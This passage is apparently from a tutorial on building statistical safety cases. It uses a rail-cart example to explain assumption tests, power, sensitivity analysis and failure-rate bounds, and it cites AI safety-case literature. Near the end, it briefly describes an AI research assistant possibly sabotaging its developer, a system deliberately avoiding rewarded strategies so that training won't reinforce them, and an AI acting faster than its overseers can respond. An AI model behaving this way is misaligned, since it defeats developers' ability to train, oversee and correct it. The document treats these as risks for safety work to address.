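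The analyst should next find out which assumption failed. The first step is to check the errors by recalculating the P value with whole trips resampled, and the second is to run the tests for hidden state and for change over time. If the rejection still holds, the analyst can average the gaps between the readings and the fitted line over each one-unit stretch of track. Each average has a standard error of about 0.01. A smooth U shape in the averages across all eight stretches suggests a curve, while a single average 0.05 above the others suggests a local fault such as a bent rail.

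The location of a bend matters as well as its size. If the slope rises from 0.1 to 0.2 at position 5 and stays there, the drift at 9 is 1.3. A bend at -1 is much less worrying, because there is a long record of what the drift does after it. The analyst can reasonably drop the stretch from -2 to -1 and argue from the rest, but they should confirm the cut on new readings because they chose it after seeing the original ones.

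After a rejection, an approximate version of the assumption often still holds. With 800,000 readings instead of 800, the standard error of the coefficient on x² would be about 0.00002. An estimate of 0.0001 would then be enough to reject linearity decisively, even though that curvature adds only 0.004 to the drift at 9. With 800 readings, an estimate of 0.002 is also enough to reject linearity. In that case the quadratic model predicts a drift of 0.99 at 9, with a 95% interval extending to 1.05, so the approximate version doesn't help the operators.

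Some guarantees for reinforcement learning still apply when an assumption holds only approximately. For example, Golowich and Moitra's bound on the loss from learning with fixed data grows with the square root of the inherent Bellman error. To use a bound like this after a rejection, the analyst has to estimate the error and assume that it is no larger at the states and actions the agent has never visited.

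### After a pass

A pass supports only the claim that violations of a stated kind, above a stated size, are unlikely inside the visited region. The curvature test has 80% power against a coefficient of 0.0021, so if the curve were that large, the test would reject in four out of five repetitions of the whole exercise. That 80% is not the probability that the track has no such curve, which would also depend on how likely the operators thought the curve was beforehand.

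Reporting only a "pass" leaves out how large the coefficient could be. The test rejects when the estimated coefficient is more than about 0.00145 from zero. Estimates of 0 and 0.0014 both pass, but the 95% interval for the second extends to about 0.0029. If a curve with that coefficient continued to 9, the drift there would be about 1.02. The analyst should therefore report the interval and convert its ends into the quantity the operators care about.

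The operators can then write their argument in three parts. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, recommend conditional claims, which include the limits within which they hold. One of their examples is that a system is safe when authorised employees use it with text-only inputs from internal sources. For the cart, the wording could be:

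| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Tested part | "We took 800 readings between -2 and 6 under policy A. They fit a straight line with a slope of 0.1, and the estimated drift at 6 is 0.6, with a 95% upper limit of 0.612. We tested for a quadratic curve at the 5% level. The test had 80% power against a curve that would add 0.09 to the drift at 9." |
| Untested premise | "Between 6 and 9, the drift never rises faster than 0.12 per unit. No reading bears on this premise. We base it on the rail drawings and the survey described in the appendix." |
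| Conclusion | "If the tested part and the premise are true, the drift at 9 is below 0.98. The danger limit is 1.0." |

The operators cannot shorten this to "testing has shown that the drift is linear", because without the boundary at 6 a reader will assume that the tests covered the whole track.

Writing the premise as a limit on the slope also shows that the conclusion depends little on linearity. The operators use the straight line only to get the drift at 6. If the curvature test had rejected linearity, they could have averaged the readings between 5.2 and 6 instead, as in the section on smoothness. With a slope limit of 0.12 from there to 9, the upper limit on the drift at 9 would be about 0.99, still just inside the danger limit.

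### How wrong can the premise be?

In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst varies an assumption to find where the conclusion fails. As the section on smoothness showed, if the slope beyond 6 is at most about 0.133, the drift rises by no more than 0.4 and the cart stays within the limit at 9. This maximum slope is a third higher than the measured 0.1.

| Steepest slope beyond 6 | Largest drift at 9 | Furthest position within the limit |
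|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 10, the end of the track |
| 0.12 | 0.96 | 9.3 |
| 0.133 | 1.00 | 9 |
| 0.20 | 1.20 | 8 |
| 0.30 | 1.50 | 7.3 |

The last column is useful when the operators can't defend a slope limit of 0.133. If their engineers will vouch only for a limit of 0.2, the operators can still argue for going to 8.

Allowing for sensor noise in the estimate at 6 lowers the slope limit from 0.133 to about 0.129. Allowing for sudden jumps lowers it further. If a rail joint might shift the drift by 0.05, only 0.35 is left for the gradual rise, and the limit falls to about 0.117. The premise in the model wording, with its limit of 0.12, would then be too weak.

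The operators can also reach the same conclusion from a weaker premise. They don't need to limit the slope at every point, because a short steep stretch does no harm if the track is flatter elsewhere. Before allowing for noise, they need only assume that the drift rises by no more than 0.4 between 6 and any point up to 9. The weakest sufficient premise is worth looking for because an engineer may be willing to sign a statement about the total rise but not one about every centimetre of rail.

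The same calculation works for a symmetry. The readings at 6 predict a drift of -0.6 at -6. If a drift below -1.0 is also dangerous, the true drift at -6 can be up to 0.4 lower than predicted without being dangerous.

### Evidence from outside the records

The operators need evidence from outside the cart's trips to judge whether a slope limit of 0.12 is believable. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest deriving a Lipschitz constant from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation, and leave practitioners to judge each case.

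Suppose the cart drifts because the rails tilt sideways, and each degree of tilt adds 0.1 to the drift. If the design drawings allow the tilt to change by at most 1.2 degrees per unit of track, the slope of the drift can't exceed 0.12. The analyst can use the cart's records to check the relation between tilt and drift from positions -2 to 6. A surveyor with a spirit level can then measure the tilt from 6 to 9 without sending the cart there. These measurements are better evidence than the drawings, which show the rails as designed, before years of wear.

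The argument still has an untested premise, though a narrower one. The tilt is 6 degrees at position 6 and may be 9 degrees or more at position 9. If the wheels start to slip sideways at 7 degrees, the relation between tilt and drift breaks down at an angle the cart has never reached. Instead of guessing about the track, the operators now need to know at what angle the wheels slip, which a wheel manufacturer may be able to tell them.

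Simulator results deserve more suspicion. If a programmer extended the straight line to 9 when writing the simulator, its output at 9 just repeats the premise, however well the simulator agrees with the records between -2 and 6. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) finds that most methods for verifying a trained policy assume that the environment's dynamics are known or accurately approximated, and it lists the mismatch with real systems as an open problem.

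Each extra premise lowers the confidence that an argument can support. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of a safety case about AI and cyberattacks in which all seven components had to be true. Reaching 95% confidence in the whole fragment required about 99.3% confidence in each component, and they doubt that anyone could justify such figures for judgements about the future.

The same arithmetic applies to the cart's argument, which has fewer components. If the operators are 97.5% sure of the tested part and 90% sure of the premise, they can be between 87.5% and 90% sure that both are true. A million more readings between -2 and 6 might remove nearly all doubt about the tested part, but the operators still couldn't be more than 90% sure of both. A second, independent line of evidence for the premise would help more. If the drawings and the survey each had an independent 10% chance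 of being misleading, both would be misleading only 1% of the time. The chances wouldn't be independent if the drawings and the survey relied on the same mistaken belief about the wheels.

### Claims about the current policy only

Often the operators don't need the cart to go to 9. They may only want to claim that the current policy keeps it safe, and that claim requires no assumption about linearity, smoothness or symmetry.

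Call a run a departure if the cart leaves the stretch from -2 to 6 or if the drift exceeds 1.0. Suppose the operators record 800 independent runs and see no departures. If the true departure rate is e, the chance of this is (1 - e)⁸⁰⁰. Setting it equal to 5% gives

e = 1 - 0.05^(1/800) ≈ 0.0037.

The operators can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.4%, because any higher rate would have produced at least one departure more than 95% of the time. When n runs produce no departures, this upper bound is approximately 3/n. Claiming a rate below 0.1% requires 2,995 runs without a departure, and claiming a rate below 0.01% requires nearly 30,000.

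This claim contains two probabilities that readers easily confuse. The 0.4% describes the cart, while the 95% describes the method that produced the 0.4%. Barrett and colleagues compare the 0.4% to a weather forecaster's prediction of sunshine, and the 95% to the forecaster's record of being right on 19 days out of 20.

Even if the departure rate is below 0.4%, the operators can't use their 800 clean runs to promise 800 more. At a rate of 0.37%, another 800 runs would have a 95% chance of including at least one departure. Marzari and colleagues likewise warn that testing alone can't rule out rare failures.

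The bound depends on the number of independent observations. If the 800 readings came from only 10 trips, then n is 10 and the bound is 26%. The same problem arises when runs share conditions. If the 800 runs took place on 20 days, and any condition that could cause a failure, such as a wet rail, affected every run that day, the operators would have only 20 independent observations and a bound of 14%.

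The claim normally does not carry over to a new policy. As Marzari and colleagues point out, a policy affects which states the system visits, so a new policy can take the cart to places it never reached under the old one. If a software update moves the turning point from 6 to 6.5, the operators have no runs under the new policy and have to start counting again.

One exception arises when both policies are deterministic and the operators settled on the new one without using the 800 runs. They can then replay the recorded states through the new policy and check whether it chooses the same action at every step. A run under the new policy is identical to a run under the old one until the first disagreement, so the new departure rate can't exceed the chance that a run under the old policy contains a departure or a disagreement. If the 800 runs contain neither, the same calculation gives the same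 bound of 0.37%. This doesn't work if somebody trained the new policy on those runs, because training could make it agree with the old policy only on the recorded states.

An agent that keeps learning has a slightly different policy on every run. If there are no departures in 800 runs, that limits the *average* departure rate of the 800 policies to about 0.4%. The latest policy's rate could be higher if it takes more risks than the earlier ones.

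The claim also ends when the environment changes, because a heavier load, worn wheels or a new sensor makes the old runs less relevant. Lee and colleagues describe an "envelope-constrained" claim, in which a system is safe while it operates within tested limits and moves to a safe state when it leaves them. For the cart, this might mean that the motor cuts out if the position passes 6.1. The operators would need separate evidence that the cut-out works and that a cart stopped at 6.1 is safe.

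### Mistakes in reporting

An analyst who has followed all the earlier sections may have run 20 tests on the cart. If all the assumptions are true and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false rejection at the 5% level is 64%. The usual remedy is to divide the 5% among the tests, so that each is run at the 0.25% level.

This remedy can weaken a safety argument, because it protects against rejecting a true assumption, while accepting a false one is worse for the operators. At the 0.25% level, the smallest curve that the test for x² detects with 80% power adds about 0.13 to the drift at 9, instead of 0.09. That would bring the drift there to 1.03, so the test can now miss curves that put the cart in danger. It makes more sense to divide the 5% only before announcing that the drift is *not* linear, and to treat any rejection at the undivided 5% level as a reason to take more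 readings before relying on the assumption. Either way, the report should list every test the analyst ran.

Trying many models leads to the opposite error. Suppose an analyst tests ten sets of features, all of them wrong, with a test that rejects each one 80% of the time. If the results are independent, there is an 89% chance that at least one set passes, and a report that mentions only that set will look like a success. The analyst can avoid this by choosing features on half of the trips and testing them on the other half. This makes the test less sensitive, because with half the readings the smallest detectable curve again adds about 0.13 at 9.

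Operators can play a similar trick with clean runs by starting a new count after every failure until even a cart with a departure rate of 1% completes 800 clean runs in a row. They should report all the runs under a given policy. One departure in 800 runs gives a 95% upper limit of about 0.6% on the departure rate, which isn't much worse than the limit with no departures.

A missing power calculation is harder for a reader to spot. A pass means very little until the analyst states the smallest violation the test could have detected and what that violation would do at 9. The power calculation has to use a violation that would matter to the operators. Some analysts instead use the size they estimated, but this only restates the P value. For instance, a P value of 0.05 always gives a power of about 50%.

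These gaps are common in AI safety cases. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies on safety cases and related arguments and found that many compared a system with a baseline without specifying how safe the baseline was or what difference would be acceptable. Many also did not report how independent, recent or reproducible their evidence was. At most a tenth linked their claims to monitoring after deployment.

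### Can a safety argument do without structural assumptions?

Researchers in safe exploration mostly think that safety can't be guaranteed without assumptions. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) calls the problem ill-posed without any assumptions about the dynamics. Its method starts with a set of policies already known to be safe, which might come from a simulator or recorded demonstrations. It adds a new policy if the highest plausible cost of a known safe policy, plus a bound on how much the two policies' costs could differ, stays below the allowed total. That bound depends on Lipschitz constants for the costs and the dynamics, so every addition to the set relies on them. Vignola and colleagues similarly assume that at least one policy is safe under all the dynamics their prior model allows.

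The impossibility proof in the previous section supports this view by showing that any set of records perfectly fits some environment where the next untried action is disastrous. Even the bound from 800 clean runs assumes that future runs will resemble past ones. Any agent that enters unvisited states has to rely on structural assumptions about them.

Fiedler and colleagues argue instead that safety should depend only on assumptions that users can verify and interpret. When they ran SafeOpt with a norm bound that was too low, the proportion of unsafe runs on one function far exceeded the 1% limit they had set. The mathematics was sound, but the guarantee relied on a false assumption about the norm, and a user would have had no practical way of knowing that it was false.

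If "verify" means checking against the agent's own data, nobody can meet this demand for unvisited states. A proposed Lipschitz constant fails it too, because readings can refute the constant but never confirm it. Estimating the bound from data, as Tokmak and colleagues do for the norm, still relies on an assumption about how the true function compares with simulated ones. But Fiedler and colleagues also make a milder demand, that practitioners should be able to judge an assumption using established knowledge of their field. This is a good standard, and it is compatible with the view that assumptions are unavoidable. For example, a rail engineer can say whether the tilt could change by more than 1.2 degrees per unit, and a survey can show if the engineer is wrong.

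### Stating assumptions in AI safety cases

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) gives some practical guidance on recording such premises. It sets out an argument that an AI research assistant, trained through debates in which two AI systems criticise each other's answers, wouldn't sabotage its developer's work. The argument has four main claims, including that the system makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues list the key assumptions separately and acknowledge that nobody can yet make a strong argument of this kind.

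One of those assumptions closely resembles the cart's problem. During training, a system might avoid trying certain highly rewarded strategies so that training doesn't reinforce them. The developer therefore needs an "exploration guarantee", meaning evidence that the system isn't passing up large rewards in this way. Records of the strategies it did try wouldn't be enough, just as readings up to 6 aren't enough for a claim about 9. Buhl and colleagues expect developers will need new techniques for looking inside a model.

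The UK AI Security Institute expects gaps like this to be normal for now. Anyone who writes a safety case for a very capable system has to make assumptions about the results of experiments that nobody has run. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, requires signatories to estimate when their models will reach a higher tier of risk and to justify the estimate, "including underlying assumptions and uncertainties". Signatories also agree to keep a log of changes to their safety framework.

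Feakins and colleagues think that much work on AI safety cases relies too heavily on tests at the end of development. They argue that aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, not because the planes didn't crash during testing. They want developers to maintain a safety case from the start of development until the system is retired. For the cart, this would mean treating a passed test as one piece of evidence alongside design decisions such as fitting a mechanical stop, and reviewing the safety case whenever the policy or the track changes.

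It also helps to keep a list of unresolved doubts. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) arranges such doubts in a table according to the part of the argument that each one threatens. One entry is that an AI might act faster than its overseers can respond, and its status is "Acknowledged, unresolved". An open doubt doesn't mean that the argument will fail, but a decision-maker can see that it is there. Barrett and colleagues recommend including people from outside the company in the search for doubts, because developers have blind spots about their own systems. The cart's table might begin like this:

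| Doubt | Part of the argument | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring sensor errors may be correlated | Tested part | Resolved by resampling whole trips |
| The wheels may slip when the tilt exceeds 7 degrees | Untested premise | Open; manufacturer asked for test results |
| A rail joint between 6 and 9 may shift the drift | Untested premise | Open until the survey |
| An update may move the turning point | Claim about the current policy | Check at every update |
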